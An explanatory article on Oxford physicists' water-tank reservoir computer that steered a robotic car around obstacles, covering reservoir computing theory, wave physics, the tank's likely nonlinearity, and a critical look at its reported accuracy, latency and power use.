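# Oxford's wave-based neuromorphic hardware for controlling a robot

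## Reservoir computing and why waves suit it

In September 2026 the University of Oxford's Department of Physics announced that a group of its researchers had steered a robotic car around obstacles using waves in a container of water. In *Robotics meets physics*, the department's account of 15 September, Indaco describes how actuators turned information about the car's surroundings into waves, whose pattern then determined the car's movement. The group also simulated a magnetic disc one micrometre across that did the same recognition tasks with spin waves, which are travelling ripples in the direction of a magnetic material's magnetisation.

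The work is in neuromorphic hardware, which is computing hardware modeled on how the brain works. It uses reservoir computing, in which a fixed dynamic system, the reservoir, transforms the input, and training adjusts only the output stage, the readout. The reservoir can be a simulated network of neurons, a laser cavity, a magnet or a tank of water. The idea that a machine can be useful when training leaves most of it unchanged makes sense only in light of how neural networks are usually trained.

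### Neural networks and the cost of training them

An artificial neuron is a small formula, φ(w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + c). It multiplies each input u₁, u₂, … by a weight, adds up the products and a constant c, and passes the sum through a fixed curve φ, usually an S-shape that levels off at both ends. In a network, the outputs of some neurons are the inputs of others. If signals run in one direction only, the whole network is a function from input numbers to output numbers. Cybenko proved in 1989 that even one intermediate layer of such neurons can approximate any continuous function (recounted in Grezes 2025, *Reservoir Computing*).

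The network's computation therefore depends on its weights, and training is the search for good ones. The standard procedure, backpropagation, runs an example through the network and compares the output with the desired one. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error and repeats the cycle, often many thousands of times. Grezes names the long training time as the procedure's main limitation. One cause is that the correction for a weight far from the output is a product of factors from all the layers in between. When those factors are smaller than one, the product shrinks towards zero, and the weights farthest from the output hardly change.

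Training is even harder when signals unfold over time. A recurrent network, in which the connections form loops, keeps some trace of earlier inputs, so it suits speech or the readings of a moving sensor. The standard way to train one is to make a copy of the network for every time step and run backpropagation through all the copies. Lukoševičius (2012) notes in *A Practical Guide to Applying Echo State Networks* that the network's behaviour can also change abruptly as the weights change, and the training may then never converge. Laboratories have since trained far larger networks by backpropagation, but this took many chips and a great deal of energy. Indaco gives energy use as one of the motives for the Oxford work.

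Neural networks are also harder to train in a physical machine than in software, where a weight is a number in memory. In a tank or a magnet, a weight would be a property of the material, and training would mean altering the material thousands of times. *An introduction to reservoir computing* (te Vrugt, 2024) gives this as the reason physical neural networks so often use a method that doesn't require altering the material.

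### Training only the readout

Researchers developed the method independently in two lines of work. Jaeger (2001), in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, came to it from mathematics and engineering. Jaeger built a recurrent network with random connections, kept them fixed, and fitted only the output weights. The network's state is a kind of echo of its past inputs, and Jaeger pictured it as a "reservoir" of dynamics that the output weights tap.

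Maass, Natschläger and Markram, in *Real-Time Computing Without Stable States* (2002), came from neuroscience and wanted to explain how brain circuits handle rapidly changing input without settling into stable states. They illustrated the idea with pebbles dropped into a liquid. At any moment the ripples carry information about the pebbles that fell recently, even though the liquid always returns to rest. They called their model a liquid state machine. Lukoševičius credits an earlier model of a processing loop in the brain with first stating the idea explicitly. Later authors grouped this work under the name reservoir computing.

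One reason so little training can suffice is empirical. Grezes reports Schiller and Steil's observation that even when a recurrent network is trained in full, the largest changes occur in the output weights. The other reason is geometric, and te Vrugt explains it with stars and circles arranged on a plane so that no straight line separates them. If the points are lifted into a third dimension by a rule that depends on each one's position, a flat sheet may separate the two kinds. A reservoir does this lifting, usually into many more dimensions than three, and training the readout only has to find the sheet.

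The readout itself is a weighted sum. Let x be the list of N numbers measured on the reservoir, for example the brightness of N points in a camera image, and let y be the list of outputs. Then

y = Wx

where W is a table of weights with one row for each output and one column for each measurement. In a recognition task there is one output per category. Training aims at 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others, and the largest output decides.

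Training requires T examples with known answers. The T lists of measurements, side by side, form the columns of a table X, and the T correct outputs form the columns of a table Y. Ridge regression, which Lukoševičius recommends as the first choice, then gives the weights in a single step:

W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + βI)⁻¹

Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. YXᵀ records how strongly each correct output goes together with each measurement, and XXᵀ does the same for each pair of measurements. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, β is a small positive number, and the exponent −1 denotes the matrix inverse, the counterpart of division. The resulting W minimises the squared error on the examples plus β times the sum of the squared weights.

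The β term is especially important for a real tank of water. Without it, the formula can produce very large weights of opposite sign that nearly cancel on the training examples, so the output depends on tiny differences between measurements. Lukoševičius warns that such a solution is very sensitive to any departure from the training conditions, and the noise in a real camera is enough to cause one. To choose β, one tries values spaced by powers of ten and keeps the one that does best on examples held back from training, without running the reservoir again. If there were 100 measurements and four categories, for example, there would be 400 weights, and the calculation would invert one 100-by-100 matrix, which a laptop can do easily. Indaco does not say which formula the Oxford group used or how many measurements went into it.

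Jaeger demonstrated this with a simulated reservoir of 100 neurons, in which about 5% of the possible connections were present, all random. The input was a sine wave, and the target was half the seventh power of that sine, a much more sharply peaked curve. Jaeger ran the network for 300 steps, discarded the first 100 to remove the influence of the starting state, and fitted the output weights to the rest. On new data the mean squared error was about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. The simulation had no noise, so a camera pointed at water should not be expected to match that precision. Still, the 100 fixed responses were varied enough for a weighted sum of them to reproduce a curve that none had been designed to follow. Maass and colleagues added that several readouts can share one reservoir, each with its own weights and task.

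### What a reservoir needs

Different inputs must leave the reservoir in distinguishable states, because no readout can separate two situations that produce the same measurements. According to *OpenPRC* (Phalak, Lor and colleagues, 2026), N linearly independent measurements allow at most N independent functions of the input history. A pixel whose brightness always rises and falls in step with its neighbour's adds no independent measurement, so an image's pixel count is a poor guide to the reservoir's capacity.

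The response must also be repeatable. The same input must produce nearly the same state each time, and slightly different inputs must produce slightly different states, or the trained weights will fail on new cases. This conflicts with the need for distinguishable states, because a reservoir that magnifies every small difference between inputs also magnifies noise. *A mathematical framework for time-delay reservoir computing analysis* (2026) concludes that the designer has to find a compromise.

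A reservoir should keep a trace of recent inputs, and the trace should fade. Telling whether an obstacle is coming nearer takes two successive distance readings, and the effect of the first must still be present when the second arrives. If the trace never faded, the reservoir's state would depend on every input since the machine was switched on, and the same obstacle would produce a different state each time. According to te Vrugt, the trace should take about as long to fade as the relevant changes in the input take to occur, so a reservoir that suits one task may lose the trace too slowly or too quickly for another.

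Finally, the reservoir must be nonlinear, meaning that its response to two inputs together differs from the sum of its responses to each. However, *PRCpy* (2024), which presents software for physical reservoirs, notes that nonlinearity in a single reservoir often reduces its memory. *Spin waves propagating through a stripe magnetic domain structure* (2021) reports that too much nonlinearity made a spin-wave reservoir worse even at tasks that require some. Te Vrugt cites counterexamples to the popular rule of thumb that a reservoir should operate close to the onset of chaos, and reports that Jaeger himself dismisses the rule as a "myth".

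Maass and colleagues proved that liquid state machines can approximate any transformation of signals that has fading memory and works the same way at all times. Grigoryeva and Ortega (2018), in *Echo state networks are universal*, proved a similar result for Jaeger's networks with a linear readout. These theorems guarantee that for any given task, some reservoir in the class will work, but they don't guarantee that a particular tank will. The practical test for a tank is to train a readout and measure its error.

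### Why waves, and why adding them up is not enough

Waves can provide many different measurements from few parts. A disturbance at one spot spreads through the whole medium, reflects from the walls, and reaches each point by several routes of different lengths. Overlapping waves add up, strengthening in some places and cancelling in others. This interference gives each point its own mixture of the inputs, and a camera records all the points at once. The reflections also supply memory, since echoes of one input are still crossing the surface when the next goes in, and friction makes them fade. However, Maass and colleagues did not regard a liquid as ideal, because it relaxes at its own rate, is the same everywhere, and has parts that act only on their neighbours, whereas a brain circuit has many kinds of elements working at many speeds.

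A more basic problem is that small waves pass through one another and simply add. Suppose two inputs launch waves of height a and b. The height of the surface at measuring point k is pₖa + qₖb, where pₖ and qₖ depend only on the routes to that point. The readout multiplies these heights by weights and adds them, so its output is also some number times a plus another number times b. Even a thousand measuring points therefore give only two independent measurements, which the readout could have taken directly from the sensors.

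The standard example of a task that such a system cannot do is exclusive-or. The inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Grezes recalls that Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that a single artificial neuron with a simple cut-off cannot learn it. For any weighted sum of a and b, with or without an added constant, the values at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same total as the values at (0,1) and (1,0). The first two therefore cannot both be below a cut-off that the other two exceed. *Versatile Quantum Machine Learning with an Ultra-low Power Photonic Quantum Reservoir Computer* (2026) reports that a linear classifier on the raw inputs of an exclusive-or task reached 33.3% accuracy, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

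Now suppose a detector supplies two numbers, the combined height s = a + b and the intensity I = s². The symbol I now stands for intensity, not the identity matrix. The readout computes 2s − I.

| a | b | s = a + b | I = s² | 2s − I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The last column is exclusive-or. Squaring makes this possible because (a + b)² contains the term 2ab, which is zero unless both waves are present. Interference gives the same result more directly, because where the crest of one wave meets the trough of the other, the height is a − b and the intensity (a − b)² is 0, 1, 1, 0 without further calculation.

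A digital chip can compute exclusive-or with one multiplication, so solving it shows only that the reservoir has the necessary nonlinearity. On a real task, the reservoir's performance has to be compared with a baseline, either no reservoir or a simple digital method in its place. If a weighted sum of the raw sensor readings can already tell the obstacles apart, the waves contribute nothing to that task.

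### Where the nonlinearity can come from

In the worked example, the nonlinearity comes from the detector. Optical reservoirs need almost nothing extra for this, since a photodiode responds to the square of the light field. Koch, Javaloyes and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Memory and Nonlinearity in Time-Multiplexed Optical Reservoir Computing*, modelled a cavity in which the light waves only add up and the photodiode is the sole source of nonlinearity. The model predicted the Lorenz system well. This is a standard chaotic system whose equations contain no products of more than two variables.

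Marcucci, Pierangeli and Conti (2019) showed in *Theory of neuromorphic computing by waves* that if the waves stay linear and the detector squares them by measuring intensity, the output can only be a quadratic function. Such a system cannot compute exclusive-or with three inputs, which needs the product of all three. Koch and colleagues found that, for signals over time, traces of earlier inputs can make up for some of the missing higher-order terms, as long as the reservoir has the minimum nonlinearity that the task requires.

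Waves can also supply the nonlinearity themselves if they are large enough. In shallow water a crest travels faster than a trough, so a wave riding on another moves differently from a wave alone. Marcucci, Caramazza and Shrivastava (2023), in *A New Paradigm of Reservoir Computing Exploiting Hydrodynamics*, used nonlinear shallow-water waves and a camera to make an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 only when its two inputs match. The 2019 theory by Marcucci, Pierangeli and Conti gives some idea of how much nonlinearity a larger task needs. In a simulation with 200 training points from the curve sin(x)/x, the error fell to practically zero only when the nonlinearity exceeded a threshold and there were as many measured channels as training points. With 20 channels the fit failed. The simulation tested the system's capacity to fit training points and left open how well it would handle new cases.

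The input can also change the medium instead of the wave. Wanjura and Marquardt (2023), in *Fully Non-Linear Neuromorphic Computing with Linear Wave Scattering*, proposed this for networks of optical resonators. Such a system is linear in the wave, because doubling the strength of the incoming wave doubles the strength of the outgoing one. But the wave scatters many times past the elements that the input alters, so its final strength depends on their settings in a strongly nonlinear way. In simulation, the system recognised handwritten digits about as accurately as a standard neural network.

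Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Polynomial Wave Computation through Recurrent Resonant Scattering*, tested a related scheme with measurements on a microwave cavity. The positions of two movable objects in the cavity encoded two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1. The task was to tell whether the inputs had opposite signs, a continuous form of exclusive-or. The scheme uses the identity (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, which is negative when the signs differ. The trained readout used measurements at five frequencies and classified 394 of 400 combinations correctly, or 98.5%. The identity requires two cavities, but the group had only one, so they reused its measurements with the direction of y reversed in place of the second.

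Input encoding does not always supply the nonlinearity a task needs. In the Oxford tank, actuators dipped into the water at controlled times. If a sensor reading sets the time of a dip, the height of the water at a given point is a nonlinear function of that reading. But small waves from two actuators simply add, so for two readings a and b, the height is one function of a plus another of b. Such a sum cannot compute exclusive-or, for the same reason that a weighted sum cannot. A response that depends on a and b jointly would have to come from steeper waves, or from the optics and camera that turn the water's surface into a pattern of brightness. Indaco attributes the processing to the interactions of the waves and does not say how much each stage contributed.

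### Why robots

The main argument for reservoir hardware in robots is that it can compute on board and respond quickly. Indaco points out that a robot in unpredictable surroundings has to make decisions on the spot, efficiently and in real time, while a remote data centre adds delay and raises concerns about privacy and security. Tanaka, Yamane and colleagues (2018), in *Recent Advances in Physical Reservoir Computing*, made the same argument for reservoir hardware near sensors in general, and added that it suits low-cost, real-time work because the readout takes little computation to train. For example, if a car moves at one metre per second and waits a tenth of a second for a server's reply, it travels ten centimetres before it can react. If the car runs on a battery, the power used for computing also leaves less for driving. These arguments apply to any computer that fits on the robot,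 including an ordinary microcontroller that costs very little, so the case for waves in particular depends on measurements of their speed and power use against such a chip.

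## The Oxford water tank and the obstacle-recognition test

The Magnetism for Intelligent Devices (MIND) group in Oxford's Department of Physics, led by Royal Society University Research Fellow Safeer Chenattukuzhiyil, built the tank. The study appeared in *Nature Communications* as "Autonomous robotic operation controlled by wave-based neuromorphic hardware". Jacob Zohar is the first author, and his co-authors include D. Pinna, G. van der Laan and Thorsten Hesjedal. Zohar is a doctoral student whose main subject, according to his Oxford Physics profile page, is how wave-based systems compute.

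Water is a stand-in for the materials that the group hopes to use eventually. The group's current focus is acoustic waves and spin waves, according to its project description at Oxford Physics, and Indaco presents the tank as a visual demonstration. The group leader calls the wave-controlled robot "an early step" in the Oxford Physics interview *Dr Safeer Chenattukuzhiyil*. With water, anyone can see the waves, and the parts are cheap. The group used small motors, an LED, a camera, control electronics and a circular metal container, which its Oxford Physics page, *Magnetism for Intelligent Devices (MIND)*, calls "a metal tin". The university's innovation company supported a patent application on the underlying hardware.

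Indaco does not give the container's diameter, the water depth, the number of actuators or the camera's frame rate. The calculations below are therefore illustrations, mostly for clean water in a container assumed to be 20 cm across.

### From a sensor reading to a pattern of waves

Information about the robot's surroundings is first converted into a schedule of dips. Indaco does not name the sensors or give the code that turned their readings into dip times.

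Timing can carry information because interference depends on it. Suppose that two actuators make waves of wavelength λ and frequency f, and that the second starts a time Δt after the first. Take a point on the surface at distance d₁ from the first actuator and d₂ from the second. The crests of the two waves coincide there when

(d₂ − d₁)/λ + f Δt

is a whole number. When it lies halfway between two whole numbers, crests meet troughs and the waves cancel.

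For waves 2 cm long, one cycle takes about 86 milliseconds (calculated below). At a point equally far from both actuators, the waves reinforce each other if the actuators start together and cancel if the second starts 43 milliseconds late. At a point 1 cm farther from the second actuator, the effects are reversed. Delaying one actuator therefore changes where the waves are strong and weak across the whole tank, and the camera can record the difference.

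The motors' timing has to repeat to within a few milliseconds for the same reading to produce nearly the same image, because an error of 4 milliseconds shifts the pattern by about a twentieth of a cycle. Long trains of waves also look the same for a delay of zero and a delay of one full cycle. To avoid this ambiguity, the designer can keep all delays shorter than a cycle, or use dips so brief that the position of each burst of waves shows when it started.

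### How fast the waves travel

Two forces flatten a disturbed water surface. Gravity pulls the crests down, and surface tension pulls the curved surface taut. Harris and Barotta (2025), in *Propulsion and interaction of wave-propelled interfacial particles*, give the resulting dispersion relation, the formula that connects a wave's frequency with its wavelength:

ω² = (gk + σk³/ρ) tanh(kH)

Here ω is 2π times the frequency, k is 2π divided by the wavelength, g is the acceleration due to gravity, σ is the surface tension, ρ is the density and H is the depth. The last factor, tanh(kH), accounts for the effect of the container's floor. It reaches 0.95 at a depth of about 0.3 wavelengths, so 6 mm of water is effectively deep for waves 2 cm long. The shallow-water nonlinearity that Marcucci, Caramazza and Shrivastava used for their logic gate would require a thinner layer or much longer waves.

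*Analogue and Physical Reservoir Computing Using Water Waves* (Maksymov, 2023) gives the surface tension of water at 20 °C as 0.0725 newtons per metre and its density as 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre. For a wavelength of 2 cm, k is 314 per metre, so the gravity term gk is about 3,080 1/s² and the surface-tension term σk³/ρ is about 2,250 1/s². Their sum is 5,330 1/s², and its square root gives ω = 73 per second. The frequency, ω/2π, is then about 12 Hz, and the crests move at ω/k, or 0.23 metres per second. They need a little under a second to cross 20 cm.

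Waves on clean water can hardly go slower than this. Harris and Barotta put the minimum at 23 cm per second, for a wavelength of 1.7 cm. Longer waves are faster because of gravity, and shorter ones because of surface tension.

A dip also makes many wavelengths at once. Since they travel at different speeds, a sharp splash spreads out into a train of ripples. The speed of the train as a whole is the slope of ω against k, which differs from the speed of the individual crests. The table compares three wavelengths in deep water. Its last column gives the time that friction within the water takes to reduce a wave to 37% of its original height.

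| Wavelength | Frequency | Speed of crests | Speed of burst | Decay to 37% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 63 Hz | 0.31 m/s | 0.45 m/s | 0.3 s |
| 2 cm | 12 Hz | 0.23 m/s | 0.21 m/s | 5 s |
| 5 cm | 6 Hz | 0.30 m/s | 0.18 m/s | 32 s |

Half a second after a dip at one edge, the finest ripples have reached the far wall, while the longer waves are only about halfway there. The camera's picture therefore depends strongly on when it is taken. An early picture gives a quicker answer, but the waves from actuators on opposite sides may hardly have met. A smaller container would shorten the wait in proportion.

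### Echoes and leftover waves

The waves reflect off the metal wall. Water cannot flow through the wall, so the reflected wave must cancel the arriving wave's sideways motion there. The heights of the two waves add, so a crest at an ideal vertical wall is twice as high as it was in open water.

A circular wall also focuses waves. Rings that start at the centre return to it, and rings that start slightly to one side converge near the opposite point. The tank's circular symmetry can reduce the number of independent measurements. If a single actuator dipped at the exact centre, all points at the same distance from it would rise and fall together, and the camera image would contain no more information than one line of pixels from the centre to the wall. Placing actuators off-centre avoids this problem.

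Friction inside the water gradually removes the waves. For weak friction, Harris and Barotta give the rate at which the height A falls as

dA/dt = −2νk²A

where ν is the kinematic viscosity, about one millionth of a square metre per second for water. A wave thus loses a fixed fraction of its height every second, and short waves lose it much faster because k is squared. A burst of 2 cm waves takes five seconds to fall to 37% of its height, during which it travels about a metre, or five times across the assumed container. The formula leaves out friction against the floor and the wall, so the waves in a real tin would die out sooner.

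By this estimate, a 2 cm wave still has 82% of its height after one second and 14% after ten, and it takes 15 seconds to fall to 5%. If the experimenter waited that long before each new input, every image would depend only on the current situation, but the tank would give just four answers a minute. With a new input every second, each image would also contain waves from several earlier inputs. These leftover waves are the reservoir's memory, but they are noise when the task is only to recognize where the obstacles are now.

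Leftover waves can also distort a recognition test. If the situations always came in the same order, traces of the previous one would help the readout identify the next, and the measured accuracy would be too high. Randomizing the order prevents this. Indaco doesn't report the order of the inputs or the interval between them.

### From the water's surface to a list of numbers

The next step converted the shape of the water's surface into a pattern of brightness. An LED lit the water, and a camera recorded the light that fell on a screen. The ripples concentrated light in some places and spread it out in others, much as ripples in a sunlit swimming pool cast bright lines on the floor.

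Indaco does not give the path of the light, so take the simple case in which parallel light comes from above and reflects off the surface onto a screen. Tilting the surface by a small angle turns the reflected ray by twice that angle. Above a trough, neighbouring rays turn towards each other and the screen becomes brighter. Above a crest they turn apart and it becomes darker. If the surface varies in one direction only, the brightness is

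B = B₀/(1 − 2LC)

where B₀ is the brightness with still water, L is the distance to the screen, and C is the curvature of the surface, positive in a trough and negative at a crest. The formula holds as long as 2LC is less than 1. Beyond that the rays cross before they reach the screen.

The camera therefore records curvature instead of height. This favours short ripples, since a ripple 0.5 cm long has sixteen times the curvature of a 2 cm wave of the same height. More importantly, the response is nonlinear, because the curvature is in the denominator. Suppose the screen is 30 cm away and two 2 cm waves each rise and fall by 0.005 mm. A trough of either wave alone brightens the screen by 42%. Where two troughs coincide, the screen brightens by 145%, more than the 84% that the separate effects add up to.

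Waves this small add linearly in the water, so all the nonlinearity in this example comes from the optics. Taller waves would also make the water's response nonlinear. By the dispersion relation, waves 2.4 cm and 1.2 cm long have the same crest speed, so a steep 2.4 cm wave stays in step with a 1.2 cm wave and can steadily transfer energy to it. Direct measurements of the surface height could show how much the water contributes, by testing whether the waves from two dips equal the sum of the waves from each dip alone. Indaco mentions no such measurement.

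The camera image then has to become a list of measurements for the readout. In an earlier water computer that Maksymov describes, the camera took five frames a second at 320 by 240 pixels, and software removed noise and reduced each frame to 50 values. At that frame rate, a 12 Hz wave goes through more than two cycles between frames. Half a cycle swaps crests and troughs, so the camera has to take each picture at the same interval after the dips.

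Reducing the image also helps prevent overfitting. A frame of that size has 76,800 pixels, so using all of them would require 76,800 weights per category. A readout with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Its score on the training examples then doesn't indicate how well it will classify new ones. The β term in ridge regression limits overfitting, but confirming that it has done so requires testing the readout on new examples.

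In the standard formula in Maksymov's review, the readout receives a constant and the raw inputs as well as the measurements from the reservoir. Including the raw inputs is legitimate, but in an obstacle test it would let the sensor readings reach the readout without passing through the water. Indaco describes recognition from the wave patterns but does not say whether the readout also received the raw readings.

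### The recognition result

Indaco reports that, after training, the system identified different obstacle situations "with up to 100% accuracy", but does not say whether this figure comes from examples kept out of training. If it does, the result is evidence that the apparatus works, because such accuracy on new trials requires the tank to produce distinguishable and repeatable patterns, and a tin of water with small motors might easily have failed on repeatability.

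"Up to" means that 100% was the best result, which could have come from the easiest of several tasks or the best of several settings. Indaco gives no average or lowest figure. Picking the best score can be misleading when tests are small. For example, a system with a true accuracy of 95% would have a 36% chance of a perfect score on a 20-case test. If the experimenters tried five equally good settings and tested each separately, the chance of at least one perfect score would be 89%.

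A system that makes mistakes can still get a perfect score on a test. If its true error rate is p, the chance of getting n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, which is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate. With 60 correct answers out of 60, the true error rate could still be about 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without a mistake.

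*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three and apply it to side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns against assuming there is no risk because no events were observed.

The n cases also have to be independent. Ten camera frames of the same waves are closer to one case than to ten. Repeating a situation within a few minutes, with the same water level and lamp, is a weaker test than repeating it on another day, after someone has emptied and refilled the container. Water evaporates and motors shift slightly, and the trained weights cannot adjust. For a machine meant to run for long periods, a test on a later day would be more informative than many more trials in one session.

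A perfect score is also more impressive when there are more situations to tell apart, because guessing is right half the time with two equally common situations but only one time in eight with eight. Even with eight, a perfect score doesn't show that the water was necessary.

Suppose three sensors report whether there is an obstacle on the left, ahead or on the right, using +1 for yes and −1 for no. For each of the eight possible situations, a readout can multiply the three current readings by that situation's three values and add the products. The total is 3 for the correct situation and at most 1 for any other. Choosing the situation with the highest total therefore identifies all eight correctly, using only weighted sums of the raw readings and no water tank. If the Oxford task had this form, 100% accuracy would show only that the waves had preserved the information from the sensors.

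The waves would contribute more if a category combined situations in an exclusive-or pattern, such as "exactly one side blocked". They could also help if the sensors reported distances and no flat boundary separated the categories. Telling these cases apart requires a baseline in which the same kind of readout, trained on the same examples, receives the sensor readings directly. Indaco doesn't report such a baseline, the number of situations, or the size of the test set. Without these details, the 100% figure supports the claim that the tank can pass on enough information to identify obstacles, but it can't show that the tank does this better than a short program.

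## Driving the robotic car with water waves

After the recognition tests, the Oxford group connected the tank to a physical robotic car. Indaco reports that the wave patterns determined how the car moved and that the car avoided obstacles autonomously.

The car is controlled in a closed loop, in which the controller's output changes the next sensor readings. In a recognition test, by contrast, a wrong answer has no effect on the next question. The car's sensor readings set the times of the dips, the waves cross the tank, the camera records the pattern, and the readout converts the image into a movement. The movement changes the car's position or direction, which changes the sensor readings that start the next set of waves.

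There are two simple ways to turn recognition into movement. The readout can pick a category such as "obstacle on the left", and a table then gives the movement for that category, so part of the driving skill comes from the person who wrote the table. Or training can use the movements themselves as the correct outputs, so that the readout produces wheel speeds directly. Indaco does not say which method the group used.

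Indaco also doesn't say whether the tank rode on the car, which matters because acceleration tilts the water's surface. If the car took one second to reach 0.2 metres per second, the slope would be about 0.02 (the acceleration divided by gravity), and one edge of a 20 cm container would stand 4 mm higher than the other. That is about 800 times the wave height of 0.005 mm in the earlier optical example. A tank on a bench, linked to the car by cable or radio, would avoid the problem, but the robot would no longer be computing on board.

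### Why a closed loop is a harder test

*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that in real driving, unlike in a fixed set of examples chosen by an experimenter, each scene depends on what the driver did before, including its errors. A late turn leaves the car closer to the wall and at an odd angle. If the training examples contained nothing similar, the next steering decision is more likely to be wrong too.

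Self-driving models can do much worse when they control a simulated car than when they plan from recorded frames. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested six models on 269 turns in simulators built from recordings of real roads. Four of the models also had scores on recorded frames, where 86–95% of their planned turns succeeded. When the models had to drive the turns themselves, the six passed 36% on average, even though the rule for success was more lenient.

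Small errors in direction explained many of the failures. Rotating the simulated car by 4° at the entrance to a junction made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Moving it sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect. When Gao and colleagues corrected the models' plans for the car's error in direction, 36 of 71 failed turns finished without incident. Corrections of the same size in a random direction fixed only three.

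In a closed loop, a model can also correct its errors. In the same simulations, the experimenters introduced errors in direction and speed 25 metres before a junction, and the models had corrected them 15 metres later. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that tests on recorded data often penalize valid alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 between scores on recorded data and closed-loop scores. Accuracy on fixed examples is therefore a useful guide to driving performance, but it can miss errors that build up.

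Waves from earlier situations linger in the tank, which adds another difficulty. When the car is moving, the order of situations depends on the driving, and "obstacle ahead" may usually come after "path clear". If the group trained the readout on situations in random order, the leftover waves during a drive would differ systematically from those in training.

One remedy is to train on situations that the robot reaches by itself. Gao and colleagues did this with a model designed only to keep a car in its lane. Training on recorded drives raised its pass rate in one simulator from 19% to 51%, and further training on its own driving raised it to 76%. This would take little computation for a reservoir, because only the readout weights need recalculating when examples are added. Indaco does not say whether the group retrained the readout for driving.

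Indaco also does not say how many drives or collisions there were, or describe the course. *BatDeck* (2024), a report on a small drone, gives comparable figures. An ordinary microcontroller steered the drone around an office using an ultrasonic sensor. Five of ten flights lasted until the battery ran out and five ended in crashes, an average of 136 metres flown per crash. With a laser distance sensor and the same avoidance program, all ten flights ended in crashes, after 4 metres on average, mostly into glass doors that the sensor missed. A robot's success at avoiding obstacles can thus depend more on its sensors than on its computer, so the Oxford car's success does not by itself show how much the tank contributed.

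### What a one-second delay means for speed and range

Indaco describes the control as real-time but gives neither the delay nor the car's speed. If the car moves at 0.2 metres per second, it travels about 20 cm in the second or so that waves need to cross the assumed container. Each command would then reach the wheels about 20 cm past the point where the sensors took the readings. That speed is plausible for a small robot. *Wavefront Propagation and Fuzzy Based Autonomous Navigation*, which concerns path-planning software and not physical waves, limited its physical robot to 0.2 metres per second because errors increased at higher speeds.

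The delay can be twice as long. If an obstacle appears just after the dips, the tank finishes the old calculation before spending another second on the new one, and by then the car has moved 40 cm. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) proposes a rule of thumb that a robot's action should last at least twice as long as the interval between the readings it depends on. With one reading per second, the minimum is two seconds, in which the car would also move 40 cm.

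The sensors have to see far enough ahead to allow for this. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, derived a formula for drones that also works as an estimate for a car. The minimum range is

R = r + v(t + m)

where r is the smallest safe distance between the centres of the robot and the obstacle, v is the speed at which they approach each other, t is the delay before the command, and m is the time needed for the manoeuvre. The table assumes that r is 15 cm and m is half a second. It compares the tank's longest delay of 2 seconds with a delay of 0.06 seconds, which is twice the time that the microcontroller system in *BatDeck* needed for one measurement.

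| Speed of car | Range needed, 2 s delay | Range needed, 0.06 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.21 m |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.65 m | 0.26 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.40 m | 0.43 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 2.65 m | 0.71 m |

A slow car can therefore avoid stationary obstacles despite the tank's delay if its sensors reach about two-thirds of a metre. If a person walks towards the car at 1 metre per second, however, the two approach each other at 1.2 metres per second and the required range rises to 3.15 metres.

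Faster computing would make a large difference here, because the calculation takes 2 of the 2.5 seconds in the formula. It would have helped little in Mandaokar and Rinner's drone, which took about 14 milliseconds to process a radar frame and about a third of a second to complete the evasive manoeuvre. Delay can matter more than accuracy even at much shorter time scales. *MCUFlowNet* (2026) compared programs that estimate motion from camera images, over 194 simulated drone flights each. The best performer lost most of its advantage when the researchers slowed its steering updates to match an older program's. Programs with that delay succeeded in 42–45% of flights, regardless of their accuracy.

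The car could also stop while the waves cross the tank. The trip would take longer, but a short sensing range would be enough because the car would not move during the delay. Starting new waves before the old ones have crossed would produce more answers per second, but each answer would still arrive a second late, and the wave patterns would overlap.

### Computing only when something changes

The group also demonstrated an event-driven version in which the tank computed only when the robot detected a change in its surroundings. According to Indaco, this reduced unnecessary processing and made control more energy-efficient and responsive.

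The saving depends on how often changes occur. If each calculation takes one second and a change occurs every ten seconds, the tank runs for a tenth of the time. The pauses also let the water settle, so the next pattern contains less of the previous one.

The power used doesn't fall to a tenth, however, because something has to watch for changes. If P₀ is the power of the parts that stay on, P₁ the power of the parts that can switch off, and D the fraction of time spent computing, the average power is

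P₀ + D × P₁

Suppose the sensors and standby electronics use 0.5 watts and everything else uses 1.5 watts. Running all the time takes 2 watts, while running for a tenth of the time averages 0.65 watts, about a third as much. Cutting the computing time further could save at most another 0.15 watts.

In *Approximate Reservoir Computing with a Semiconductor Laser for Reducing Energy Consumption*, Ito, Kanno and colleagues (2026) modelled a laser reservoir and found that taking fewer measurements per second increased the laser's energy use per measurement, because the laser drew constant power. The same would be true of the LED in the Oxford tank if it stayed on between events.

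The car's sensor readings are unlikely to change at regular intervals. On an open floor they may stay the same for a minute, while near several obstacles each turn can change them within a second. The tank would then run continuously, just when the car most needed to respond quickly. Event-driven operation lowers average power use, but it does not shorten the time waves take to cross the tank.

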